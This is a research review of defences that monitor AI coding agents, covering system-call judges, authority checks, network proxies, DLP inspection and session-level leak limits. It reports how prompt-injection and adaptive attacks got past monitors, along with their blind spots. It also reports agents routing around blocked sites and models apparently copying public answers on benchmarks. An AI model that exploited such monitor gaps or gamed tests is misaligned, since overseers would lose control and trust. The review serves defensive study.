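Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer against 340 attacks. AgentBouncer holds system calls while a language model judges them. They took 85 harmful goals, such as deleting system files or sending data to an outside server, and delivered each in four ways: through text added to the task, a dishonest tool, a malicious script already on the machine, or code hidden in the project. Meanwhile, the agent worked on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with tests to check the solutions.

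AgentBouncer reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 99.4% with no defence to 10.6% (36 of 340). When there was no attack, the agent solved 72.9% of the problems with AgentBouncer and 71.5% without it, so the checks did not noticeably harm its work. AgentBouncer refused at least one operation in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of them failed as a result, because many programs can continue after a single refusal.

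The other defences show why it matters where a control gets its information. Drift, which compares tool calls with a plan, stopped about two thirds of the attacks that came through the task text but none of the others, in which the tool calls looked harmless and the damage happened inside the tools. A version of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, judged each tool call and stopped nearly as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but it refused so much that the agent solved only 1.2% of the problems.

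AgentSentinel, which monitors system events but reacts after they happen, let 33.8% of the attacks succeed. In 24 of them, all the damage was done before it could kill the program. It also had trouble with network traffic because it could not read web addresses or request contents. In 100 attacks that used the network, it classified the connection to the attacker as safe 32 times. AgentBouncer's judge, which gets this information from a decrypting proxy, made the same mistake only twice. The two systems differ in other ways, but the result supports reading requests and not only their destinations.

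Most of the attacks that got past AgentBouncer were not clearly harmful by themselves. For example, the agent might read a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. In other cases, the judge's input showed that a program was trying to change a settings file but not what it would write there.

AgentBouncer made about 28,000 decisions per task and used the language model for only eight of them. It made the rest using its preset list and its earlier decisions. Joos and Pradel calculate that calling the model every time would have taken more than 25 hours and cost about $13 per task. AgentBouncer actually added $0.0036 and 47 seconds to a task that otherwise takes a minute. When it allowed only what was on the preset list, it stopped every attack, but the agent solved only 8.2% of the problems.

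### Holding actions and checking authority

*Kairos* tested whether a monitor can be strict without making the agent useless if it holds doubtful actions until more evidence is available. The experiments used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated applications, such as banking, with 97 tasks and 629 cases in which an attacker places instructions in something the agent reads.

With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the agent, the monitor reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with the monitor and 82.7% without it. A strict version that refused every doubtful action, instead of holding it for a second judgement, gave about the same protection, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its tasks.

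The benefit was smaller on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which the agent must change its plans as it learns more. Attack success fell from 37.8% to 1.7%, but under attack the agent completed only 37.1% of its tasks, compared with 55.5% without the monitor. Later steps often needed the result of an action the monitor was still holding. Tasks that continued past one held action succeeded at 90% of their usual rate, while those that continued past two or more succeeded at 62%.

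The judge increased the number of tokens, the units of text a model processes, by 17.7% in normal use and 33.6% under attack. The monitor itself added about two milliseconds to each file operation and one to each network request.

These attack results test the monitor's judgement more than its boundary. AgentDojo's tools are simulations inside one program, so no real files or network traffic crossed the virtual machine's boundary. Instead, an adapter passed each tool call to the monitor with its name and arguments. In real use, the monitor would receive only file operations and web requests, which might make the same decisions harder.

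Li and colleagues built PACE, which checks each tool call against what the user's request authorizes and where the call's data came from. They tested it on eight benchmarks with three models. In 79 comparisons, each covering one type of attack on one model, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 and tied for the lowest in 14. Usefulness on the full benchmarks fell by at most three percentage points.

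A separate experiment on a sample of the same benchmarks was less favourable, with PACE cutting the share of completed tasks from 66.7% to 33.3% on the sample's 60 AgentDyn cases. Most of the security came from checking whether the user had authorized an action's effects. The full system was no more secure than some simpler versions, although parts of it reduced unnecessary refusals. Li and colleagues recorded running times but do not report how much PACE adds to running time or cost.

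The table shows one main result for each defence. The task-completion figures for AgentBouncer and Kairos come from runs without attacks, and the figure for PACE comes from AgentDojo's usefulness score.

| Defence | Test | Attack success, without and with defence | Tasks completed, without and with defence | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBouncer | 340 attacks during coding tasks | 99.4%, 10.6% | 71.5%, 72.9% | 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task |
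| Kairos | AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0%, 2.7% | 82.7%, 85.1% | 17.7% more tokens without attacks |
| PACE | AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Luna, most successful attack type | 100%, 8.1% | 73.8%, 72.1% | Not reported |

The rows cannot be used to rank the three systems, because the same defence can perform very differently in another test. CaMeL, which writes a program for the task before the agent reads any outside material, let through 0.2% of AgentDojo's standard attacks in the experiments for *Kairos*. When Li and colleagues tested it with GPT-5.6 Luna, it let through 36.1% of the same type of attack. For Progent, which limits tool calls to what a task needs, the figures were 11.5% and 53.1%. The model and the way researchers adapt a defence to a benchmark may matter as much as the defence's design.

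### Attackers that adapt

Joos and Pradel used a fixed set of attacks, and no attacker revised an attempt after AgentBouncer refused it. A fixed set helps compare defences because each faces the same attempts. It can also expose a blind spot, as it did for the defences that missed everything inside a tool.

The 10.6% success rate cannot show how likely a determined attacker is to succeed, because the researchers chose which attacks to include. No attack succeeded in 11 of the 17 categories, and an attacker who knew this would pick from the other six. A defence may also fit the test too well. One of the systems that Joos and Pradel compared with AgentBouncer used rules written for the collection from which they took their harmful goals, so they consider that system's score optimistic.

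*Kairos* also tested its monitor against adaptive attacks, using a benchmark called AutoDojo in which a language model rewrote each attack over six rounds to get past the defence. The attacks succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The attacks that got past the monitor involved tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the judge mistook the attacker's instructions in that document for the user's.

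This attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked. *Kairos* treats the result as a minimum, because someone who knew how the judge worked could write more persuasive text. The study excluded attempts to escape from the virtual machine or hide data in permitted traffic.

Li and colleagues gave their attacker more information, including PACE's decisions and the first check each action failed. The attacker had up to 50 attempts at each of 30 attack goals. It reached 21 goals against an undefended agent and none against PACE. With so few goals, the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11.4% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

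The choice of goals also favoured PACE. All 30 required an action that the user's request did not authorize, which is what PACE's authority check looks for. Li and colleagues examined all 629 attack cases in AgentDojo and found that 375 were of this kind. The other 254 required actions that passed the authority check, so other parts of PACE would have to stop them. The adaptive test did not cover any of these 254 cases.

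### Tests of network controls

Few researchers have tested network controls on agents directly. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a July review, found just one paper for its network egress category. Later studies and ones the review missed help fill the gap, though each addresses a different question.

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to summarize web pages that contained hidden instructions. They measured leaks from network traffic rather than from what the agent told the user. Over 480 runs, the agent leaked private data about 89% of the time, and checks on its final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. The summary could look normal even after the agent had sent the data.

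This is strong evidence for recording traffic at the exit, since the user may see no sign of a leak in the conversation. Lan and colleagues also found that network controls, such as a list of allowed domains, worked considerably better than defensive instructions in the prompt. But their agent used a small model and had the secrets in its context, so the 89% is weak evidence about current commercial agents.

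*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under increasingly strict rules. Under the strictest, all traffic went through a proxy that allowed only 205 domains, most of the file system was read-only, and the agent had no administrator rights. Each agent's success rate fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose by between 16% and 167%.

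These rules made seven tasks impossible. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights alone lowered it to 66.9%, so the proxy and the other restrictions together lowered it by less than two more percentage points. This split may depend on the order in which the researchers added the restrictions, but it suggests that a broad allowlist need not reduce success much.

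One reason is that agents found other ways to get what they needed. The tasks' standard solutions used 21 domains that were not on the list, but the network rules alone made only one task impossible. For the rest, a permitted site had an equivalent file. This helps honest work, but it also shows that a list of 205 domains leaves many routes open.

Blocked network requests were the most common obstacle, occurring in 500 of the 2,051 runs with complete records. Those runs averaged more than ten blocked requests each. Agents rarely gave up early. On two closely studied tasks, the typical cost roughly tripled, almost always because the agent built a replacement for something it could not use. An operator reading the proxy's log is therefore likely to see many refusals from agents that are only trying to finish their work, which may make a real attack harder to notice.

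Restricting the network also appears to change how agents solve problems. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports a test at Cursor, a coding-tools company, on software problems whose solutions were already public. When Cursor removed the projects' history and limited network access to package registries, one model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The models had apparently been finding some of the answers instead of working them out. Because Cursor made both changes at once, the scores do not show how much of the drop came from limiting network access.

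### How close the controls came to checking everything

Complete mediation requires a check on every action, and no single control in the guardscope tests did this, even for 15 simple actions. The harness checks covered the seven tool calls. ActPlane covered seven of the other eight actions, and the firewall blocked the type of connection that ActPlane missed. Together, the three would have checked or blocked all 15 actions, but Toyoda and colleagues did not run that combination, and doing so would still have left the other 11 paths untested.

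AgentBouncer came closer for the operations it handles, but most of its answers come from a list or an earlier decision. Two of the 36 successful attacks got through because AgentBouncer reused an approval too broadly, which supports Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered results. Asking the language model again would not reliably have stopped both, because in one case the model approved the same access when the attack arrived in other ways.

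Most of the other successful attacks involved requests that did not look harmful when AgentBouncer evaluated them. Complete mediation lets a checkpoint stop any action, but the checkpoint may still lack the information needed to identify a harmful one.

A single exit needs to check only what leaves the agent's environment. Before each run, Davidovich and colleagues tried several ways around their proxy and discarded the environment if any worked. This routine is sensible for any operator, and it also catches a proxy that has failed to start. However, it covers only the routes the testers thought of, and an agent may spend hours looking for others.

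## Data loss prevention: evidence on inspecting outgoing content

A checkpoint that can read every request must still determine whether the content should leave the company. Companies faced this problem with employees' emails and uploads long before they used agents. Many bought data loss prevention (DLP) software, which inspects outgoing content for sensitive data and blocks or reports it. Most of the evidence on content inspection therefore concerns people, and only part of it applies to agents.

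### Four ways to recognize sensitive content

Suppose the shop from the currency task keeps this note about a customer, with a standard test number in place of a real card:

> Refund Dana Whitlock's order to card 4111 1111 1111 1111. She cancelled because her doctor has diagnosed epilepsy.

The simplest DLP method looks for patterns, such as 16 digits starting with a 4, and then uses a checksum to reject most chance matches. Card numbers use the Luhn formula, which doubles every second digit starting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of 10, which is true for only one random number in ten. The method needs no list of customers, but it would also flag a test number that a coding agent might well quote from a payment company's public manual.

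Exact matching compares outgoing text with the shop's real records. The software hashes each name and card number in the customer table, does the same for the words and numbers in outgoing text, and looks for matching hashes. A rule might require a name and a card number from the same record, so it would not flag the manual. The software finds only what is in the table, so someone has to keep it up to date.

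Fingerprinting software looks for copied passages. It splits a confidential document into overlapping runs of words, called shingles, and stores their hashes. The note's second sentence produces six three-word shingles, starting with "she cancelled because" and "cancelled because her". Replacing "doctor" with "physician" changes three of them, but the other three still match. *A Holistic View on Data Protection for Sharing, Communicating, and Computing Environments* (2022), a review of such methods, lists missed leaks of altered data as a weakness of shingles.

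A trained classifier learns from examples of sensitive and harmless text. It can recognize that the note mentions a diagnosis even if the note wasn't among those examples, but it may classify a public article on epilepsy the same way. Palo Alto Networks' vendor guide *What Is DLP (Data Loss Prevention)?* lists all four methods, along with software that reads text in images.

Now suppose someone rewords the note: "Ms Whitlock wants her money back now that she has learned she has epilepsy."

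| Method | Finds in the original | Finds in the reworded note | Harmless text it may flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern with checksum | Card number | Nothing | A manual with a test card number |
| Exact matching | Name and card number together | Nothing, unless the surname alone is enough | A receipt sent to the customer herself |
| Fingerprint | Copied sentences | Nothing | Standard phrases that many documents share |
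| Trained classifier | Diagnosis | Probably the diagnosis | An article about epilepsy |

Some fingerprints survive rewording better than others. *Root causes, ongoing difficulties, proactive prevention techniques, and emerging trends* (2023) describes one by Shapira and colleagues that keeps the core of the confidential content and discards the rest. According to *A Holistic View*, a robust fingerprinting method from 2013 requires extensive indexing of both ordinary and sensitive documents.

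*Automated Big Text Security Classification* (2016) describes a typical system in which the software releases anything it classifies as harmless. A missed leak triggers no alert, and investigators can find it later only if the checkpoint also logs the traffic it allows.

When the software finds something, it can do more than block the request. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway between a payments company and outside language models. Depending on the use case, the gateway blocks the request, removes the sensitive parts, or replaces each sensitive value with a realistic substitute and restores the original in the reply. With substitutes, a model could help with a refund without receiving the real card number. The gateway finds sensitive data using patterns and a trained model that the company runs itself, so no text goes to an outside service before inspection.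 The paper claims only that the gateway reduces exposure, not that it stops every sensitive value from getting out.

### Measured performance

*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) compared pattern matching with language models on 1,000 synthetic documents. Of these, 250 were harmless and the rest contained sensitive or malicious material in six categories. Each system had to name the category.

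| System | Correct category | Harmless documents flagged | Time per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterns, including the Luhn check | 52.7% | 12.8% | 0.2 milliseconds |
| Local model trained for the task | 95.0% | 2.0% | 4.4 seconds |
| Four commercial models from 2025 | 75.4–79.9% | 22.4–63.2% | 6–24 seconds |

The patterns identified 84% of the documents with passwords and keys, but none of the medical or confidential ones, which rarely have a fixed form. The commercial models all used the same prompt and were not adapted to the task, so their results are weak evidence of what a current model could do with better instructions.

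For DLP, putting a sensitive document in the wrong category matters less than labelling it harmless. The local model put only 68 of the 100 medical documents in the right category, but it filed the other 32 under personal or confidential data, so a filter would still have stopped them. It labelled only about 7 of the 750 sensitive or malicious documents as harmless, an estimate derived from the published figures.

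Real traffic is likely to be harder than the main test, which was synthetic, as was at least half of the local model's training material. The model scored 93.8% on 500 documents from public collections, but 83.8% on the 80 emails from the energy company Enron, the test's closest match to office traffic. The software also reads only the first 6,000 characters of each text file, which falls short of complete mediation. Dobrovolskyi did not test deliberate rewording.

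Test documents can also contain text that reveals their sensitivity label. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) found remnants of official secrecy markings in its documents, such as a notice against distribution on the internet, and removed them before comparing models. A classifier can score well by spotting these remnants, which would be missing from an agent's summary of the same document.

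### Measuring volume instead of recognizing secrets

None of the four methods can read text that the sender has encrypted. *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic* (Borders and Prakash, 2009) therefore measures how much information outgoing web requests can carry beyond their predictable content. This amount is the most a sender could leak through those requests, however well they disguise it.

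Most of a web request is predictable. The browser sends the same identifying information each time, and the address usually comes from a link on a page it has just loaded. The measuring program reads those pages, runs their scripts in a simulated browser and lists the links. If the next request follows one of n links, the program counts log₂ n bits for the choice. If the request matches no expected request, it counts the changes needed to turn the closest expected request into the real one. The program also adds a few bits for timing, such as six bits for a request that comes within three seconds of the last.

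Borders's 2009 patent application for this technique, *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content*, reports results from 30 days of browsing by ten people. Their 507,505 requests averaged 980 bytes each, of which only 15.8 bytes were unpredictable. Ordinary compression software reduced the requests to an average of 132 bytes. In a chart of one working day, a 100-kilobyte leak barely showed in the raw traffic but stood out in the count of unpredictable bytes.

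The result depends on how well the program predicts requests. *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP* (Borders and Prakash, 2008) describes an earlier version that did not run scripts. That version counted 37,218 unpredictable bytes in a half-hour webmail session, compared with 3,964 for the later version.

At 15.8 bytes per request, the ten volunteers sent about 27 kilobytes of unpredictable data per person per day. That is enough for more than 800 encryption keys of 256 bits, so the method, like any capacity limit, can still let short secrets through. The volunteers were colleagues, friends and family, and Borders left out the text of their webmail to protect their privacy. Such free text is hard to predict, and the program counts it in full.

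A proxy would now need to intercept TLS to make these measurements, because it has to read both pages and requests. The method should work well for some agent traffic, because package downloads follow published lists and many queries repeat. But it would count almost all of a comment on the issue tracker as new information.

### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose a hundred agents make a total of a million requests a day, and 10 of these are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, and it misses one harmful request. At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take about 84 hours of work every day.

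For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 harmless requests. No published test comes close to demonstrating a rate that low. At the 2% that Dobrovolskyi measured, a million requests would produce 20,000 false alerts. The rate may be lower on ordinary traffic, which probably contains fewer confusing cases than that test, but a test with 250 harmless documents is too small to confirm even a rate of 0.1%. If a detector flags none of the 250, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Confirming 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless documents with no false alarms.

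Fixed formats help by reducing the number of requests that need a detector. Suppose 95% of requests have a form the proxy can check completely, such as a query for one of five currency pairs. Only the remaining 50,000, which contain free text, go to the detector. Another option is staged review, in which a slower second check examines each alert before a person does. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the true alerts and dismisses 95% of the false ones.

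| Arrangement | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on all requests | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Detector on free-text requests only | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Detector on all requests, then second check | 8.1 | 50 | 14% |
| Free-text requests only, then second check | 8.1 | 2.5 | 76% |

The table assumes that all ten harmful requests contain free text and that the second check's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Staged review lets nearly two of the ten harmful requests escape instead of one, because the second check can dismiss true alerts but cannot recover anything the detector missed.

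Suppose the company instead narrows the allowlist, so that seven of the ten harmful requests go to sites no longer on it. The proxy refuses those seven without having to recognize their content, and the detector has to find only three harmful requests among the 50,000. The share of its alerts that are real then falls from 15% to about 5%, although the company is safer than before. This share therefore measures workload and is a poor measure of protection. The proxy should not raise an alert for every refusal, since Davidovich and colleagues' tests showed that honest agents run into blocked sites all the time.

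The order of the stages also matters. At 4.4 seconds per document, Dobrovolskyi's local model would need 51 machines running continuously to read a million requests a day, while one machine could check them all against the patterns in a little over three minutes. If the patterns ran first and passed only their matches to the model, the model might never receive the sentence about epilepsy, because the patterns identified none of the medical documents. Sorting requests by destination and format first avoids this problem, and three machines would be enough for the 50,000 that remain.

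### What companies report

Security staff also report many false alarms in surveys, though most of the figures come from firms with a product to sell. For *The DLP Disconnect* (2025), Cyberhaven surveyed 300 security leaders about older DLP products, which compete with its own. On average, the leaders considered 51% of alerts false, and 65% said harmless alerts overwhelmed their team.

That is far below the 99% in the calculation above. One likely reason is that a DLP alert counts as true if it correctly identifies sensitive data, even if nobody meant harm. An employee who emails a card number to the wrong colleague breaks a rule, and such slips are much more common than theft.

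The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, named false positives among the burdens of DLP in *Nearly One Third of Organizations Are Struggling to Manage Cumbersome Data Loss* (2023). The release drew on the association's *Data loss prevention and data security survey*, which collected 2,673 responses in late 2022. Netskope, a security vendor, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Cohen (2026), in *The cost of false positives in DSPM*, cites a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a training organization, in which 73% of respondents called false positives their leading challenge. That survey covered threat detection in general, not just DLP, and Cohen's company sells data classification tools.

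There is much less evidence on alerts that nobody reads. Prophet Security's *Why Most DLP Alerts Go Uninvestigated* describes teams that close minor alerts automatically or investigate them only when another warning supports them. It also notes that accidents and theft often look alike at first. But it is a vendor's blog post and gives no figures.

Many DLP products can run in a monitor-only mode, which reports sensitive content without blocking it. Cyberhaven does not report how many companies use this mode, but its respondents had weakened their DLP in other ways. Some 44% had turned off inspection of archive files and 42% of large files. Between 32% and 39% had exempted the finance, human resources or marketing department. Each exemption lets data leave uninspected, as an unmonitored second exit would. These exemptions also suggest that a checkpoint may lose some of its coverage if it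 interrupts too much work.

In Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 433 professionals, only 16% of those who had experienced data loss said that DLP blocked their most significant incident before the data left. Jazz Security, which sells a new kind of DLP, sponsored the survey. The question also favours failures, because an attempt that DLP stops is less likely to become a company's most significant incident, and the 16% figure leaves out companies that lost nothing. It is therefore not an estimate of how many leaks DLP stops. The survey's other main result, that only 29% of respondents could routinely produce a 30-day report of the sensitive data that went to generative AI tools, is harder to attribute to these biases.

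Self-reports are good evidence that false alarms wear people out and that companies switch off controls. They cannot measure how much DLP misses, because respondents don't know about undetected leaks. In Cyberhaven's survey, 73% of respondents thought it likely that data had left without their knowledge, but this is an opinion about how often leaks go undetected.

### Accidents and theft

Records from DLP software avoid some of these problems. Security Point Break (2026), summarizing Verizon's annual report on data breaches, reports that unapproved use of AI tools had become the third most common non-malicious insider action in Verizon's DLP data, after rising fourfold in a year. Employees submitted source code more often than any other type of data. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026), 67% of users accessed AI services on company devices through non-company accounts.

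Respondents to Proofpoint's *2024 Data Loss Landscape* (2024), a survey by another DLP vendor, named careless users as the most common cause of data loss. Proofpoint also states in the report that 1% of users are responsible for 88% of data loss events. But according to its longer explanation, this figure counts alerts from its software, which may be false. Proofpoint also warns there that insiders may steal documents slowly to avoid detection, so a person with few alerts is not necessarily harmless.

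Detecting sensitive data does not distinguish accidents from theft. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) cites Cyberhaven's records of 7 million workers, in which 34.8% of the data submitted to AI tools was classed as sensitive. If a third of ordinary submissions are sensitive, an alert about sensitive content is almost no evidence of intent. The paper also notes that honest work and deliberate theft now use the same interface and route.

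### From employees to agents

None of these surveys measured how well DLP works on agents. In the introduction to its survey of 1,253 security professionals, Netskope (2026) argues that most companies' tools were built for human users and for data in recognizable forms, whereas agents complete their actions before anyone reviews them. Netskope sells security for AI systems, but its point about speed is sound. An alert that a person reads the next morning is of limited use if the agent has made another 10,000 requests by then.

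Agents also reword text as a normal part of their work. An employee who leaks a document often attaches it or pastes from it, which fingerprints can detect. An agent that summarizes the same document in a public comment may not repeat any three-word sequence from it, even if the agent means no harm.

Passwords, keys and card numbers are an exception because they stop working if reworded. If an agent carelessly pastes an error log into a comment, any keys in the log remain intact, and pattern matching or exact matching can find them. These methods are useful against accidental leaks, but an agent that hides data on purpose is as hard to catch with them as a person who does so.

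The main advantage with agents is that their work can be specified more tightly. An employee may have good reasons to write to thousands of people and websites, but the agent in the currency task needs only three destinations, and the proxy can check the form of every request to two of them. The checkpoint can check whether the task needs a request, rather than whether the request contains something sensitive. Only the comment then requires a judgement about content, and a person could read it before the agent posts it.

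Operators can also be stricter with agents than with employees, whose complaints lead companies to exempt whole departments. An agent can wait ten minutes for a second check, although someone may be waiting for its work. If a hundred copies of an agent keep triggering the same false alarm, one correction to the rule or the agent's instructions may fix the problem for all of them, which is rarely possible with a hundred employees.

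How much easier an agent's traffic is to specify than an employee's depends on the task. An agent that researches a subject across the open web needs many destinations and writes its own search queries, so its traffic is not much easier to specify. Companies could split such work between one agent with access to the web and another with access to the private files, so that neither needs both a broad allowlist and sensitive data.

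### Counting over a whole session

In February 2026, Lan and colleagues found that leaks spread over several requests can escape inspection that considers each request separately. They based this on how little each request revealed, not on a trial against a commercial DLP product, and they tried their content filters only on leaks contained in a single request. The reasoning applies to any detector with a threshold, because a sender can make as many requests below the threshold as the rules allow.

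Suppose the proxy holds any request with more than 1,000 bytes of unpredictable content. An agent that makes 10,000 requests a day could still send nearly 10 megabytes without triggering the rule. If the proxy also keeps a running total for the session and holds any request that takes the total past 2,000 bytes, an agent sending 999 bytes at a time is stopped at its third request. Borders and Prakash's method would suit this total because it counts new information and ignores repeated text. In the currency task, the comment might use 600 bytes of the allowance and the exchange-rate queries only a few bytes.

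*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) makes a similar case for a customer service agent's replies to outsiders. Each reply may reveal only a fragment of a confidential document, but thousands of replies may be enough to reconstruct most of it. Besides counting requests, a monitor can look for long series of nearly identical requests and for activity that repeatedly approaches a limit without exceeding it.

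The total number of unpredictable bytes sent in a session is more informative than the session's alerts, because it reflects how much the agent has sent and does not depend on the detector recognizing any of it. Suppose the million requests belong to 2,000 sessions of 500 requests each. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests at random, about 39% of harmless sessions will contain at least one false alert (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰), so flagging every session with an alert would be nearly useless.

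The limit has to fit the task. An agent that writes documentation will send far more new text than one that fixes a bug, so a single limit for both would either interrupt the documentation agent or hardly restrict the bug-fixing one. No practical limit prevents an agent from sending a short secret, so keys still need to be replaced with placeholders.

If a restart or a handoff to a sub-agent counts as a new session, the total returns to zero and a long leak may look like several small ones. Keeping a total for each task would work better, and the delegation records described earlier make this possible because they link all of a task's sessions. A second total for each destination over several weeks would help with slow leaks across tasks, but it would require keeping records for longer.

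A limit on the total data an agent sends in a session is easier to enforce with a single exit, because one component can count everything. If an agent has three exits with separate counters, it can use the full allowance at each and send three times as much as the operator intended. The exits could share a counter, but then all three would depend on it.

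## Field measurements: the checkpoint as a target

A proxy can reliably inspect content and count what leaves only if it handles traffic correctly and stays under its owner's control. Companies have long run proxies for their employees' web browsing, alongside firewalls and remote-access gateways. Researchers have measured how often this equipment weakens the security of the connections it inspects, and breach investigators count how often attackers get in through it. Few of these measurements concern AI agents, so their relevance depends on how closely an agent's proxy resembles the older equipment.

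### What interception does to a connection

When a proxy intercepts TLS, the program relies on the proxy to check that the website is genuine. If the proxy accepts a forged certificate, the program cannot detect it.

*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to detect interception from the website's side. A browser opens a connection with a message that lists the encryption methods and optional features it supports, and each family of browsers has a characteristic list. The browser then names itself in the web request. If that name is Firefox but the opening message lists methods that Firefox has never supported, another program must have made the connection. For example, 82% of intercepted connections offered an optional feature called Heartbeat, which none of the four main browsers had ever supported.

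The researchers applied this test to 7.75 billion connections in 2015 and 2016. They found interception in 4.0% of connections to Firefox's update servers, 6.2% to a group of shopping sites, and 10.9% of US connections to Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for other sites. Two earlier studies had found rates of 0.2% and 0.4%. The Cloudflare figure is the least certain, because many automated programs that connect to it falsely identify themselves as browsers. The Cloudflare rate was 31% before the researchers narrowed the data to large US networks that mainly serve ordinary users.

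They then graded connections from A, as secure as a modern browser's, to F, so weak that an attacker on the route could decrypt the traffic. They compared the proxy's grade with the one the browser would have earned without the proxy to see whether interception had improved or weakened security.

| Intercepted connections | Less secure | Severely broken (F) | More secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox updates | 65.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
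| Shopping sites, all | 26.5% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| Shopping sites, through network proxies | 62.3% | 58.1% | 0.9% |
| Cloudflare, US | 45.3% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

The paper's introduction gives higher figures for the share made less secure (97% for Firefox, 32% for the shopping sites and 54% for Cloudflare), but its detailed breakdown adds up to the figures in the table.

The network proxy row is the closest match to an agent's outbound proxy, because much of the other interception comes from antivirus software on people's own computers. Durumeric and colleagues tested twelve network products with their default settings. Eleven weakened the connection. Five of those did so severely, three because they did not check certificates properly. The one product that passed copied the browser's list of encryption methods. Administrators could have improved many of the others, but the settings were confusing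 and often undocumented. Of 25 networks with especially high interception rates, mostly at financial firms, government agencies and educational institutions, 24 had weaker connections as a result.

These products date from early 2016, so the rates cannot be assumed to hold for current software. Mitmproxy, which several of the agent designs use, was not among the twelve. Some of the poor grades came from old encryption methods that software libraries were already starting to drop. But standards also rise over time, so a proxy that nobody updates can fall behind. RC4, a common encryption method, was acceptable in browsers when the shopping data was collected in 2015 but counted as a weakness by the time of the Cloudflare data in May 2016.

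The comparison is also different for agents because, without a proxy, their traffic comes from scripts and command-line tools. These may be less secure than a modern browser, and sometimes the agent has turned off their certificate checks. In the Cloudflare data, proxies improved 14% of intercepted connections, largely because the browsers behind them were outdated. A well-maintained proxy could similarly improve connections from an agent's scripts. Operators can test a proxy against public sites that deliberately present expired or forged certificates, and should reject any version that accepts one.

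US-CERT (2017), the US government's computer emergency team, cited the study in an alert and told organizations to "carefully consider the pros and cons" before they inspect encrypted traffic, but did not tell them to stop. If an agent's operator only needs to restrict hostnames, decryption adds this risk with little benefit.

### Break-ins through network equipment

A badly encrypted connection helps an attacker who is already along the route, while an attacker who breaks into the proxy gets everything that passes through it.

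Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Network devices, such as routers and firewalls, were involved in 5% of the breaches for which investigators knew what equipment was affected, about the same share as laptops, phones and other user devices. The network-device share was 1.5% the year before. Verizon originally published 0.3% for that year, but has since moved some remote-access cases from the server category to the network category, and 1.5% appears to be the old figure under the new rules. If so, the share roughly tripled. Comparing the two published reports directly gives a seventeenfold rise, much of it due to the reclassification.

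Attackers also target network checkpoints through zero-days, flaws they exploit before the vendor has a fix. ITPro's *Organizations hit by 90 zero-day vulnerabilities last year* reports that 43 of the 90 zero-days Google tracked in 2025 were in products for businesses, a share that Google Cloud describes as a new high. Just over half of the zero-day exploitation that Google attributed to state espionage groups targeted security appliances and edge devices, the equipment between a company's network and the internet. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Google counted 14 zero-days in edge devices and considers this an underestimate. Many of these devices cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on ordinary computers, so break-ins are harder to notice and leave less evidence.

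Governments have responded mainly to the oldest equipment. In February 2026, the FBI, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and others warned in a fact sheet that state-backed attackers were exploiting firewalls, routers and remote-access gateways that no longer receive security fixes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian federal agencies to list their edge devices and replace unsupported ones within 12 to 18 months, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026). The order covers software as well as hardware, including virtual networking devices, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*.

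A remote-access gateway has to accept connections from the internet, but an outbound proxy should accept them only from the company's own agents, so an outsider cannot connect to it directly and try an attack. The breach figures therefore probably overstate the danger to a well-placed outbound proxy, and are a better guide for a gateway that someone has left open to the internet. An outbound proxy can still receive hostile input, because it processes replies from outside websites and an agent under the influence of prompt injection can send it almost anything.

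### How long flaws stay open

Exploiting software flaws has become the most common way into a company. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) attributes 31% of breaches to it, excluding those caused by employees' errors or misuse. Companies fully fixed only 26% of the known exploited flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to do so rose from 32 to 43 days. These figures cover all kinds of software.

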